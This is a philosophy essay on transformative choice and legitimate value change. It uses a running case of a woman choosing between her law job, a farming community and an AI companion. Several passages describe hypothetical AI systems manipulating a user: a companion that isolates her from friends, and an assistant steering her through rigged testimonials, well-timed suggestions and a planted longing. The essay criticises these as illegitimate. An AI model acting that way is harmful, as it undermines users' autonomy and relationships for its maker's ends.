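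People do make such judgments, and doing so doesn't require measuring the absolute strength of a desire. But Mara can make them only after the change, which may have distorted her memory of how much she used to care about her work. An assistant advising her beforehand would have to predict her judgments from other people's reports, which may be distorted in the same way. The method is least reliable for the companion, because its maker would profit if users exaggerated how much their feelings had grown.

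### Is a future self someone else?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that L. A. Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats future selves as third parties. His formula closely resembles those that combine the preferences of different people, whereas Paul thinks people should regard a future self as fully integrated with the present one. Chan makes a related point about Pascal's wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. If faith would turn an unbeliever into a different person in the relevant sense, the believer's happiness gives the unbeliever no self-interested reason to convert. Likewise, the life with the companion that Mara would later rate a 10 may not benefit the Mara who is choosing.

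In the Open for Debate post, Pettigrew notes that the idea of a divided self has a long history, including some interpretations of Buddhist doctrine, David Hume's work and feminist criticism of the unified self. He also allows the present self to give its own values somewhat more weight, which few people would accept from a trustee acting for strangers. These points make the picture less odd, but they don't fully answer Paul. One person can use a weighted average to take two outlooks seriously, so using one doesn't require believing that Mara is a committee. But Pettigrew's reasons for counting the other selves, that they could complain and that the present self may owe them something, depend on comparing them to other people.

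R. A. Briggs (2015) offers an alternative based on prudence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Briggs gives a person's actual preferences priority over those they would have had in other circumstances, but does not favor present preferences over future ones. So if Mara stays in her job, it would not matter what she would have thought after years with a companion.

But while Mara is deciding, the future preferences she will actually have still depend on her choice. One way to apply the idea is to take each option and average the ratings that the selves who would exist if she took it give to all three lives, weighting those selves equally. If she takes D, they are the present Mara and the Mara after D, whose average ratings are 4.5 for the job, 3 for the farm and 5.5 for the companion. If she takes G, the averages are 4, 6.5 and 1, and if she takes S, they are 6.5, 3.5 and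 1. On this reading, whichever option she takes has the highest average rating by the preferences she actually has, even though her present self gets half the weight each time.

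## Judging how the values came to change

None of these weightings depends on how Mara would come to love the farming community (G) or the AI companion (D). In the fourth answer, that history is decisive. Her later 9 deserves respect if she makes an informed choice to try farm life and learns to love it that way, but her later 10 deserves much less if the companion crowds out her friends and she makes the best of what is left. On this view, a change of values is legitimate if the way it happened gives no reason to discount the new values, but it is difficult to say which ways meet that condition.

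### The fox and the grapes

In a fable that Aesop and La Fontaine told, a fox can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, made the story the standard illustration of adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what they can get. He was arguing against the utilitarian idea that justice should be judged by whether people's wants are satisfied. He points out in the title chapter that, by that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so because he is convinced that he can't have them, so his preferences hardly justify keeping them from him.

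The fable doesn't quite fit the idea, as Richard Holton notes in his preface to a later edition of Elster's book. A fox who believes that sweet grapes are sour is mistaken, and one taste would correct him. A fox who has stopped wanting grapes is the harder case, because new information wouldn't bring back the old desire. He has made no mistake, and his desires are satisfied.

Holton identifies two reasons Elster gives for not settling the matter by whether people's desires are satisfied. The first is that if people's preferences adapted without limit, they would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so their satisfaction couldn't guide a choice. Mara is in this situation because all three of her options are self-ratifying. The second is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

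Someone who knows that an option is closed may deliberately learn to want what remains, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it is compatible with autonomy. But in the fox's case, a blind causal mechanism working "behind his back" brings his desires into line with what he can reach.

### What is wrong with the fox's change

Both the fox and the Stoic end up wanting what they can have, so the objection to the fox has to rest on how his wants changed. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) finds three accounts of the difference between them in Elster's work and argues that none succeeds.

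| Proposed difference | Colburn's objection |
|---|---|
| The fox's change is purely causal, and planning is not | Planning has causes too |
| The fox's change is unconscious, and planning is conscious | People get hungry and sleepy without planning to, and their autonomy doesn't suffer |
| Drives shape the fox's preferences, while meta-preferences shape the planner's | Adaptation can produce the meta-preferences as well |

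Colburn proposes that the fox's preference has a *covert* explanation, one that would stop explaining the preference if the fox knew about it. In an example he takes from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and people leave their seats wanting ice cream. If the manager tells them about the frames, they may find some other reason to want ice cream, or they may disown the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames alone no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold. Similarly, the fox can't go on sincerely believing that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because they are out of reach.

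This proposal doesn't count hunger as covert influence, because people can know exactly why they are hungry and stay hungry. It also gives an adviser something to check. Colburn claims that people must be free of covert influence to decide for themselves what is valuable, but leaves open whether that is enough. It probably isn't, because addictions and threats can change people without hiding anything from them.

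A hidden origin may also be harmless. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with a preference just because a covert influence produced it. He suspects that Colburn confuses what caused a preference with what justifies it when discussing someone who learns what caused her desire for ice cream and keeps it anyway. He adds that what started a preference may differ from what sustains it now. A better test might be whether the person would reject the preference on learning where it came from, and Bruckner thinks Colburn is sympathetic to this condition.

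Bruckner had earlier defended adaptive preferences, arguing that many that philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth acting on. Suppose a violinist injures her hand and comes to prefer teaching to performing. She might never have preferred it if she could still play, but it would be odd to tell her that her love of teaching doesn't count. Bruckner uses the person's own appraisal to tell which adaptive preferences are worthwhile, and he now thinks this appraisal should cover both the preference and the process that formed it. Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, also rejects Elster's view that autonomy and adaptation are fundamentally at odds.

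Mara needs some such defence even if she stays in her job (S). After passing up the farm, she thinks slightly less of farm life, much as the fox does of the grapes. An assistant that discounted every preference that had adjusted to circumstances would also have to discount her contentment in the job.

### Working towards a value one only partly understands

Character planning is a demanding model of good change because it requires people to know which preferences to cultivate and then set about cultivating them. Few people come to love music or their neighbours that way. Elster himself warns against assuming that everything that results from action can be brought about intentionally. Stendhal wanted to be natural but couldn't become so by trying, and most insomniacs stay awake longer if they try to sleep. If only planned changes passed the test, many of the best changes would fail it.

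Agnes Callard describes a change that the person is aware of but hasn't fully planned. She calls it aspiration and, according to Katsafanas's *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (2019), defines it as a rational process of working to care about something new. One of her examples is a student who takes a class to learn more about music for its own sake. The student suspects that there is more in the music than she can hear. She wouldn't need the class if she already fully appreciated the music, but without some inkling of its value she would have no reason to go for the music's own sake.

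According to the publisher's description of Callard's *Aspiration*, the student therefore acts on a proleptic reason, one she acknowledges to be defective. Her old view of what matters conflicts with the one she is trying to acquire. She can't settle this conflict by deliberating, since each view has its own standards, so she works at seeing things in the new way until she does.

According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Aspiration*, Callard rejects the assumption, common among philosophers who discuss transformative choices, that a person makes one decision to be changed and the rest then unfolds by itself. There may still be a moment when someone says "let's go for it", but Thomason explains in another review of the book that Callard sees it as part of a longer journey. On this view, Mara wouldn't have to choose today between a life she rates at 4 and one she will rate at 9.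 She could spend a month at the farm, notice what she had begun to appreciate, and then decide whether to go back.

She can also come to rely on the companion in small steps, agreeing to each extension of its role by the values she holds that day. Aspiration differs because the person knows she understands the value poorly and is trying to understand it better, so she can be disappointed. The music student may find after two years that she hears no more in the music than she did at the start. Someone who drifts into relying on a companion isn't looking for anything in particular, so she can't be disappointed in this way.

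Callard also has to explain how a person can bring about the change herself. In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), a chapter of the book, she considers a dilemma. If the person's new values are continuous with her old ones, she seems only to have worked out what she already valued, but if they aren't, it is hard to see how she, rather than something else, produced them. Callard answers that the aspirant models herself on the person she is trying to become. This gives a lot of authority to a later self who doesn't exist yet, and Mara has several possible later selves to choose from.

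One safeguard is that other people can judge an aspirant's progress. In a passage that DemystifySci quotes, Callard writes that at some point it becomes appropriate for someone to tell the aspirant to try harder, or to give up because it isn't working. The judge should know both the subject and the person. An old friend who had worked on a farm could do this for Mara, and the farm's effect on Mara wouldn't have changed the friend's own standards. An assistant that had advised her for years might know her better than anyone, but it couldn't independently judge a change it had recommended.

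Aspiration covers only some legitimate changes. The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that Callard's aspirants have an intellectual respect for their pursuits but no desire to engage in them. Plenty of people take up gardening because it looks pleasant and later come to care about it deeply. They had no proleptic reason, yet nobody would call the change illegitimate. Aspiration is evidence that a change is legitimate, but its absence is weaker evidence that something went wrong.

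### Causing change and preventing it

Nora Ammann (2023), who applies these ideas to AI, argues in *1. Premise one* that human values are malleable, partly because people have limited minds and live in a world that keeps presenting them with things they have never considered. To take any view of something truly new, they have to form new values. They may replace an old value, add a new one alongside it, or refine it, as when someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things comes to think it also means not misleading people with true ones.

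In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract from the same year, Ammann concludes that developers should avoid AI systems that cause illegitimate changes of value and also systems that forestall legitimate ones. An assistant that held Mara to her present ratings for life would make the second mistake even if it never influenced her.

She uses "legitimate" in a procedural sense, as political philosophers do when they ask whether a government came to power in the right way. She doesn't ask whether the new values are good. A change of values also changes the standard for judging it, so she thinks it is unclear how anyone could judge whether the new values are good, but people can still examine how the change happened.

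Ammann's examples all end with someone loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it too. Most people would object to what happened to Elsa but not to what happened to Daniel. Since both end up loving jazz, the objection must be to how Elsa's values changed. According to Ammann, Daniel determined the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point, while the cult's methods undermined Elsa's ability to do the same, even if she chose freely to attend the first meetings.

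Finley's case is less clear. A recommender system shows Finley a lot of jazz videos, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley wasn't looking for anything, the company designed the system largely to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive use. But Finley could have closed the app far more easily than Elsa could have left the cult. Ammann finds elements of both legitimate and illegitimate change here, and accepts that legitimacy may come in degrees.

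Legitimate change can fail to happen in a less obvious way, which Ammann describes using the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. When people express a value as a number, they attend to what the number measures and stop noticing what it leaves out. Schools that rely on grade averages may lose sight of curiosity and not notice the loss, because they are no longer looking for it. An assistant that optimised for a fixed list of Mara's values might have the same effect. Seeing a 4 beside farming, it would never mention the friend's invitation to visit, and Mara would have no chance to discover that the 4 was too low.

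### Where self-determination runs out

Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point that she still needs to test on cases such as parenting and education. Parents choose most of what shapes a small child, who can't stop or redirect much of it. If all of this influence were illegitimate, nobody would have legitimate values.

People who commented on her argument added harder cases. One suggested that a change is illegitimate if something physically interferes with the brain, as when an iron rod through the skull alters a man's personality. But antidepressants also act directly on the brain, and many people are glad of them. Perhaps the difference is that people take them voluntarily, but someone might also agree to take a drug without knowing that it would give them schizophrenia. Full knowledge doesn't settle whether a change is legitimate either. Someone might be offered a million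 dollars for each pill that makes them 1% more like a murderer, and so more willing to take the next one. They could understand this perfectly, choose every pill, and become someone they would originally have been horrified to become.

Another commenter thought that a change might be acceptable even if nobody could stop it halfway, just as crossing a hanging bridge may be worthwhile although stopping in the middle is dangerous. In that commenter's view, such a change is fine if the person endorses it now and would still endorse it if they knew much more. Ammann sees the appeal, but doubts that there is a single fully informed version of each person, and points out that nobody knows what that version would accept. She admits that her criterion would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, but she would rather forgo some good changes than give up a protection against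 much worse ones.

The remaining difficulty is that a procedural test takes Mara's present values for granted if it looks only at what an AI system does to her. A commenter observed that powerful people have long shaped others' values for their own ends, for instance by stirring up aggressive nationalism, and suggested that employers have taught people to prize career success for its own sake. Ammann agrees, and says that nobody can judge legitimacy from outside their own history. Law firms might be partly responsible for Mara's 6 for her job, though that alone doesn't make her present values illegitimate.

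### Mara's two histories

In Mara's table, the farm and the companion look alike because she rates each low now and high afterwards. Elster thought that adaptive preferences usually involve thinking less of what is out of reach, while planning usually involves thinking more of what is within reach. Both happen in each of Mara's changes, so this doesn't separate the two options either. After G, her rating of the farm rises by 5 and her rating of the job falls by 4. After D, her rating of the companion rises by 9, and her ratings of the job and the farm fall by a total of 5. Colburn reads Elster's remark as a description of typical cases, not a definition, and Mara's ratings support that reading.

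In a version of the case with more history, Mara visits a friend at the community and senses that working alongside other people might give her something the law doesn't. She tells her assistant, which arranges a week there in February and another in July, puts her in touch with two people who left, and, after each stay, asks whether she wants to go on. She takes unpaid leave before she resigns.

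Mara only wanted the companion to help with her diary. The system learns that she talks to it more on evenings when a dinner has fallen through, and it begins to suggest that she cancel plans when she sounds tired. Her friends ring less often. She starts to say that people are exhausting and that the companion understands her.

| Test | Farm | Companion |
|---|---|---|
| Colburn: could she know what explains her preference and still hold it on that basis? | Yes, she likes the shared work | No, she thinks people are exhausting, but the real explanation is that she has lost touch with them |
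| Bruckner: does she approve, on reflection, of the preference and of how it arose? | Yes | Probably, but the same change has shaped her reflection |
| Callard: was she working towards a value she partly grasped? | Yes | No |
| Ammann: could she slow, stop or redirect the change? | Yes, after every stay | Less and less, as the alternatives fell away |

The verdicts depend on these histories, not on whether the choice involves a farm or software. Suppose the community takes newcomers' phones, keeps them short of sleep and discourages outside friendships. Mara, meanwhile, tries the companion for a month at a time, knows how its maker earns money from it, and has friends who ask her how it is going. Her ratings could be the same as before, but the verdicts would be reversed. This is the main advantage of judging by history, since a rule based only on ratings can't treat the two cases differently.

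### Approving of the process that produced the approval

If the assistant decides whether the change was legitimate by asking Mara afterwards, it faces the original problem again, because the change may have shaped her answer. A thorough change may alter her views on persuasion and dependence as well as on companions. She might then say that the system was right to keep her away from tiring people and should have started sooner.

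The table shows how four routes might look to her before and after, again with invented answers.

| Route | Mara before | Mara after |
|---|---|---|
| Farm, through trial stays | Accepts | Accepts |
| Farm, through isolation and lost sleep | Rejects | Accepts |
| Companion, through open monthly trials | Accepts | Accepts |
| Companion, through crowding out her friends | Rejects | Accepts |

The last column has the same answer in every row, so it doesn't distinguish the routes. In the notation for self-ratifying options, one could replace each option *a* with a pair of an option and the route to it. If taking any route leads her to prefer it, every pair can be self-ratifying.

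Colburn discusses the same weakness in theories that define autonomy by higher-order approval. In an example he takes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a woman has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she strongly wants not to have such disobedient desires. If the higher-order desire always takes priority, she would be more autonomous if she suppressed her dislike of the dishes. Friedman thinks the opposite may be true. Colburn adds that the woman's wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little. Requiring a third level of approval doesn't help, because the same upbringing could have shaped that too.

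Checking whether her values fit together wouldn't help either. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences, while sour grapes does not. If Mara praises the companion but still believes that friendship needs another person, her views are in obvious tension. A system that also changed her beliefs about friendship would remove that tension, so a thorough manipulation would pass a coherence test more easily than a clumsy one.

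A more promising reply is to judge the process by facts rather than by Mara's approval. How she feels about it doesn't affect whether her friends stopped ringing because the companion had cancelled on them, whether her explanation of her preference is true, or whether she could have left in the third month. Colburn's test and Ammann's both rely on facts of this kind, so an investigator applying them could conclude that the process was illegitimate even if Mara was delighted with every stage of it.

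This stops the regress within the case, but someone still has to decide which facts matter. If Mara's later self says she is fine with covert influence, a defender of Colburn's test must explain why the test still applies to her. Colburn argues that autonomy is valuable and covert influence undermines it, but he concedes that this won't persuade people who understand autonomy differently or don't think it important. Everyone's standards also have a history, so it would be too much to demand standards that nothing has shaped. To judge whether the companion's route was acceptable, it is enough to use standards that the companion didn't produce. Mara's present standards for persuasion may come from her parents and law teachers, but none of them had anything to gain from her answer about D.

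### A process that only looks self-directed

Once developers know that an approved change has trial periods, regular questions and a visible exit, they can add those features to almost anything. An assistant built to steer Mara towards D could still let her take every step herself. It could time each suggestion for an evening when she was likely to accept, and show her only the former users who had come back. It might even supply the inkling by remarking from time to time that she seems to long for someone who really listens. Mara would then explore that longing, believing it was her own.

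Some of this is well described as covert influence. If Mara takes up the companion because she trusts the assistant's rigged selection of testimonials, she would no longer have that reason if she learned how it chose them. The assistant could run a version of Colburn's test in advance by telling her what it was doing and why. If the plan works only while she doesn't know about it, the process isn't her own.

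The test shouldn't exclude all hidden techniques, however. Colburn credits an anonymous referee with the case of someone who has tried and failed to change their own preferences, and so asks an expert in covert methods to do it. This person knowingly chooses to be influenced in ways they won't see. Mara might likewise ask her assistant to get her to enjoy exercise by any means, honest or sneaky, without telling her which. She would then need to know the aim and who chose it, but not the methods.

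Disclosure also fails to catch an assistant that predicts people very well. Suppose it finds a hundred truthful ways to introduce Mara to the companion, works out which one will lead her to love it, and uses that one. It then tells her everything. She shrugs and says she likes the companion for its conversation, which is true. Nothing about how she was persuaded is still hidden, and she took every step willingly.

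Comparing two assistants that have exactly the same conversations with Mara shows what is still troubling. One would have dropped the subject if she had disliked the first week. The other had a second approach ready for that case, and a third in case the second failed. Mara's reactions determined where she ended up with the first assistant, but only how she got there with the second. Ammann counts a change of values as genuine only if the person could have taken a different path, because otherwise it might just be the unfolding of something already there. The same idea counts against an assistant that leaves only one outcome open. The record of what happened is the same for both assistants, so an investigator would also have to find out what each would have done if Mara had resisted.

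Mara has the right to stop using the companion whenever she likes, but after a year she no longer wants to, because using it has removed her reasons for stopping. The right therefore protects her mostly in the early weeks, or later if she has said beforehand what should count as a reason to stop, such as not having seen a friend for a month.

### Asking both selves about the route

The best reply to both objections combines the facts about the process with the judgments of Mara's earlier and later selves. A process would be acceptable only if Mara accepts it before it begins and still accepts it afterwards, each time with a full description that includes what the assistant would have done if she had resisted. Pettigrew proposed a similar double requirement for nudges, but his concerned whether the nudge did people good, while this one concerns how they changed.

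The change has not influenced the earlier Mara's verdict, and the later Mara knows what going through it was like. The later Mara may love the farm and still object that the assistant never told her about the winters. The assistant could have ignored this complaint if it had asked only the earlier Mara, and would never have heard it if it had asked the later Mara only whether she was satisfied.

The requirement is also less restrictive than requiring unanimous agreement on outcomes. Mara's present self would veto the farm as an outcome but can accept trial stays there. Of the routes in the table, the double test permits the trial stays and the open monthly trials, and excludes the two that work by isolating her.

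But she has to judge the whole route, not just the next step. In the murder pill example, someone who would take one pill for a million dollars might refuse an offer of a hundred pills after considering who they would turn into. Similarly, "try this for a month" and "let this become the centre of your life over two years" may describe the same first month, and Mara's present self could reasonably accept one and reject the other. An assistant that can predict the likely course of events has to use the longer description.

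The double test will sometimes block a good change. Someone with severe depression may refuse every treatment, including one they would be grateful for within weeks. The young Russian who feared becoming more generous would refuse anything that might make him so, even an honest conversation with the peasants on his land. A defender of the test could say that other people may still argue with him, because ordinary argument leaves him free to answer back, and that only stronger methods require his consent. That seems right for the Russian but less satisfactory for the patient, whose refusal comes from an illness that may not respond to argument.

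It will also let some bad changes through. Friedman's obedient woman might accept training that made her even more obedient, both before and after she went through it. She could read a complete description of it, choose it freely and be able to leave at any time. Her earlier judgment is independent of the training, but not of the upbringing that made the training attractive.

The same goes for a Mara who approaches the companion openly. She might suspect it offers a kind of closeness she can't yet appreciate, try it month by month with her friends' knowledge, and end up rating it 10 after a process that both her selves accept. By every test of how she changed, her 10 is now as good as the 9 she would give the farm. Anyone who still thinks she has made a mistake must be relying on a view of what is good for her.

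## Judging by the person's good, or choosing in order to find out

If Mara seems to have lost something even when she takes up the AI companion (D) openly, we can say what she has lost only if we have a view of what makes a life go well that doesn't depend on her own opinion of her life. Some philosophers offer such a view. Others start from Mara's own judgment and improve it until it belongs to neither her earlier nor her later self. L. A. Paul suggests that she could choose a new life to find out what it is like and who she would become.

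### Contentment under deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen argued that deprived people often adjust their wants to what they can get, so their contentment is poor evidence of how well their lives are going. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows tended to be especially deprived. A planner who relied on these answers would give the widowers priority for medical care. Sen proposed looking instead at people's "capabilities", meaning what they are actually able to do and be.

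Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), turned this idea into a list of ten capabilities that every society should secure for its members up to a threshold. They include bodily health, practical reason (being able to plan one's own life) and affiliation (being able to live with and care about others). Jayamma, a woman in the book, carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less pay than the men and without their chances of promotion. She didn't waste energy resenting what she couldn't change, but Nussbaum does not think her acceptance made the arrangement fair.

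Nussbaum's list concerns what people can do, whether or not they choose to do it. Someone who fasts with food in the house has a capability that a starving person lacks. If Mara spends her evenings with the companion but could still make friends and plan a week unaided, she has kept the relevant capabilities. If she can no longer do these things after five years, she has fallen below the threshold, however happy she is. An assistant using this view would advise against D if it expected that loss. It would have little to say about whether she should stay in her job (S) or join the farming community (G), since both lives are probably above the threshold.

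In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader treats the troubling kind of adaptive preference as a deficit in flourishing, whereas Elster treats it as a lack of autonomy. Such a preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing. The person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing and, Khader expects, would probably give it up after thinking it over in better ones. A woman who eats last and least may have reasoned well about how to keep the peace in a household she can't leave. Khader wants outsiders to work out with her what would help, rather than overrule her on the grounds that she can't think for herself.

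If the companion gradually crowds out Mara's friends, her preference for it may fit this definition. An assistant following Khader would help her see people again and then ask what she wants. But if Mara chose D openly, with money, friends and a career, she did not form the preference in bad conditions. Khader's account then gives no reason to call her preference adaptive, and anyone who still objects to D has to argue directly that it is a worse life.

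### Disabled people's testimony

Elizabeth Barnes objects to the way people apply this kind of reasoning to disability. Many disabled people say they are content with their lives, and observers often reply that they have merely made the best of a misfortune. Barnes argues in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016) that this reply is circular. Contentment with a situation is suspect only if the situation is bad, and disabled people's testimony is important evidence about whether theirs is. Someone who is sure that disability is bad can explain away any amount of testimony. In a hostile society, people could use the same reasoning to dismiss a gay person's testimony that they are glad to be gay.

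According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnes regards disability as a "mere-difference" rather than a "bad-difference". Disability may bring real hardships, especially in a society built for other bodies, but on this view it does not by itself make a person worse off. Barnes also observes that society readily offers disabled people the role of "brave inspiration", but not that of a "thriving person in an unconventional body". People who have no concept of the second role may mistake a disabled person's ordinary contentment for courage.

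This argument doesn't imply that contentment proves a life is good. A doctor could examine the widows near Calcutta and find illnesses they hadn't reported. But an assistant that advises against D has to identify a loss without assuming that nobody can live well with an AI companion. It might point out that Mara couldn't cope if the company closed the service. People who already live with companions might answer that their lives are different and no worse, and the assistant should count their testimony as evidence.

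### When welfare does not rank the options

Paul and Sunstein look to welfare where later approval is indeterminate, but they see serious questions about incommensurability. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Dougherty and colleagues give the example of choosing between the freedom to pursue one's own projects and the joy of watching a child grow up.

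If the job and the farm were equally good for Mara, a slightly higher salary would make the job better. If neither life is better even with the higher salary, the two were not equally good, and a single number for each life can't represent how they compare. Welfare may therefore rule out D without ranking S and G. An assistant could tell Mara this, and shouldn't invent a winner by adding up scores.

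*Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) proposes a more modest way to judge people's good, by relying on prudential rules of thumb. A cafeteria manager doesn't know which customers would benefit from seeing healthier food first, but displaying it prominently does little harm and probably helps many of them. An assistant might similarly assume that people usually do badly when one relationship replaces all the others.

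Such rules hold for most people but not everyone. The customer who wants a burger can still easily get one, but if the assistant is wrong about Mara and persuades her, she may miss a life that would have suited her. A rule of thumb is therefore a better reason to warn her than to steer her. Someone also has to choose the rules, and if the developer does, the assistant will judge her choice by the developer's idea of a good life.

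### A better-informed Mara

Idealised judgment is a standard closer to the person. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and on Railton's account this is why they are good for him. Philosophers call this kind of account an ideal adviser theory.

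Hausman accepts this kind of correction for false beliefs. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned, which is a mistake by her own preferences. Preferences themselves are harder to correct. Hausman imagines a friend with borderline diabetes who knowingly eats two helpings of chocolate mousse and regrets it the next morning. To call her choice a mistake, an economist has to decide that the morning's preference is her true one. But behavioural economists have found that people often construct their preferences when they choose, so there may be no truer preference to recover.

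Eliezer Yudkowsky applied idealisation to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI system should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, insofar as their extrapolated wishes agreed. He meant this for humanity as a whole, but an assistant could apply the same idea to one user by asking what a wiser and better-informed Mara would want it to do.

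Becoming wiser and better informed may itself transform Mara. If her adviser needs to know all three lives from the inside, a description won't be enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul distinguishes picturing one's present self with a child from seeing that future as the parent one would become. Paul thinks people can't do the second in advance. The adviser would therefore have to live each life, at least in a simulation, and each life would change the values she brought to the next.

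Let f_G(u) be the values that someone with values u would have after living on the farm, and f_D(u) the values they would have after living with the companion. If the order makes no difference to Mara, then

f_D(f_G(u_0)) = f_G(f_D(u_0)).

There is no general reason to expect this. Suppose each life leaves the adviser with the values in Mara's table for that option, whatever she valued before. An adviser who tries all three lives will then recommend the one she lived last. Of the six possible orders, two end with the job, two with the farm and two with the companion, so advisers who have lived the same three lives can disagree about what Mara should do. If the first new life instead changed the adviser's values in a way that later ones couldn't undo, her recommendation would depend on which life came first.

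David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), considers an adviser who experiences each life, forgets it before starting the next, and remembers them all together at the end. The order of the lives then has no effect, but the adviser still needs some set of values for comparing the memories. Sobel also doubts that one person could know every life from the inside. For example, someone who knows what the wider world offers can't also experience the life of an Amish person who doesn't.

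Yudkowsky recognised that an extrapolation could branch, and called this "spread". An AI system that acts only where the branches agree would recommend none of Mara's options, because her three later selves disagree about how to rank every pair of them. The three selves might still agree on smaller things, such as not selling her flat in the first year.

The assistant could also idealise Mara less, only correcting her beliefs and giving her time to think. The order in which she learns things should then matter less, but the judge would be much like the present Mara.

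### Decisions outside ordinary rational choice

Perhaps no method of calculation can settle a choice like Mara's. The philosopher Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. The big decisions that it doesn't fit, which she calls "opting", have four features:

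- The choice is likely to transform the person's core beliefs and desires.
- The person can't reverse it, or could do so only at a prohibitive cost.
- The person knows this and believes that there is a real choice to make.
- The rejected option keeps a "shadow presence", and the person may go on measuring their life against it.

On the usual account, a choice is rational if it best satisfies the person's desires, given their beliefs. Ullmann-Margalit calls these beliefs and desires the person's "rationality base", and a big decision replaces one base with another. One of her examples is King Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved. Oxford University Press (2021) gives the example of someone who wants to spend a lot of time with a friend's family, but expects to pick up the family's preferences, beliefs and habits. Any cost-benefit analysis would have to use the person's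 current mindset, which the choice will change.

Ullmann-Margalit adds that nobody can foresee their new rationality base. This is less of a problem for Mara, because her assistant can predict her later ratings. But the prediction doesn't determine which ratings should count. Dougherty and colleagues think decision theory works well for unfamiliar experiences, but they agree that its standard form provides no method for taking account of future preferences that differ from present ones.

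People who make big decisions aren't necessarily irrational, since there may be no rational method for them to follow. Ullmann-Margalit suggests that they can still choose reasonably by breaking the decision into smaller, reversible steps. Someone offered a professorship in an unfamiliar country could teach there for a term and then spend a year there with their family before deciding. Mara's trial stays on the farm would fit this advice.

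Small steps can also lead to what Ullmann-Margalit calls "drifting", in which people know they are making decisions but don't notice that the decisions are big. They may end up locked into a career or marriage they never definitely chose.

Ullmann-Margalit also describes "converting", in which a person feels there is no choice. She speculates that people sometimes escape a hard decision by making one option seem inevitable to themselves. An assistant could make farm life seem inevitable to Mara by telling her she was obviously made for it.

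### Choosing in order to find out

In *Transformative Choice*, Paul (2015) limits the argument about parenthood to decisions based on what being a parent would be like, so it does not rule out choosing rationally on another basis.

The mystery box example was meant to show that other people's testimony can justify choosing an unknown experience. Dougherty and colleagues add that behaviour is evidence too. Someone who doesn't know what it is like to be a dog can still see that a dog racing along a beach is enjoying itself. The evidence about major life choices is often thin or conflicting, but they point out that this problem is not limited to new experiences.

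According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that people who rely on this evidence are not choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like. Paul also holds that an authentic choice requires people to assign the value themselves. *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul 2019) imagines a man blind from birth who is considering an operation that would let him see. An expert could tell him that green will be his favourite colour, but he still wouldn't know what seeing green is like. After the operation, he may find it harder to get around, and his relationships may change. Paul thinks that knowing the nature of the new life can help a person understand why such difficulties are worth bearing.

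Dougherty and colleagues see no conflict between authenticity and testimony. They distinguish imagining an experience from the inside from trying to satisfy one's own preferences. Authenticity plausibly requires trying to satisfy one's own preferences, and testimony can help with that. Someone who looks into the mystery box because everyone else loved it is still pursuing what they themselves want.

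That is convincing when the person's preferences stay the same. For cases where they change, Paul points out that nobody should have a frontal lobotomy just because everyone who has had one seems happy afterwards.

Paul proposes that people can choose for the sake of "revelation", which means discovering what a new life is like and who they will become in it. Mara would ask whether she wants to discover this, including what she would then care about. She can answer from her present preferences without knowing what she will find, and she may refuse. Paul argues that people who remain childless, even if they would be happier as parents, may be choosing authentically to stay who they are. Revelation doesn't require a happy result. In a passage quoted in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul writes that even a choice that brings hardship reveals what it is like to live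 with the consequences.

One objection is that curiosity is a poor reason to have a child or marry someone, because it leaves out concern for the other person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Paul could call this a moral objection that would apply equally to choosing out of self-interest. *Choosing to be changed* argues that revelation can't be the only basis for the choice, because it leaves out moral reasons and the person's practical identity, the sense of who they are that guides their major decisions. Mara, for example, may have clients who depend on her and may see herself as someone who finishes what she starts.

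Revelation also gives little help in choosing between two new lives because, as Callard objects, it provides no way to value one discovery above another. Mara would discover different things on the farm and with the companion, and D might offer the bigger discovery because it would change her more. Paul says the person must choose to discover one kind of life over another, but a general desire for discovery can't explain why she would choose one rather than the other.

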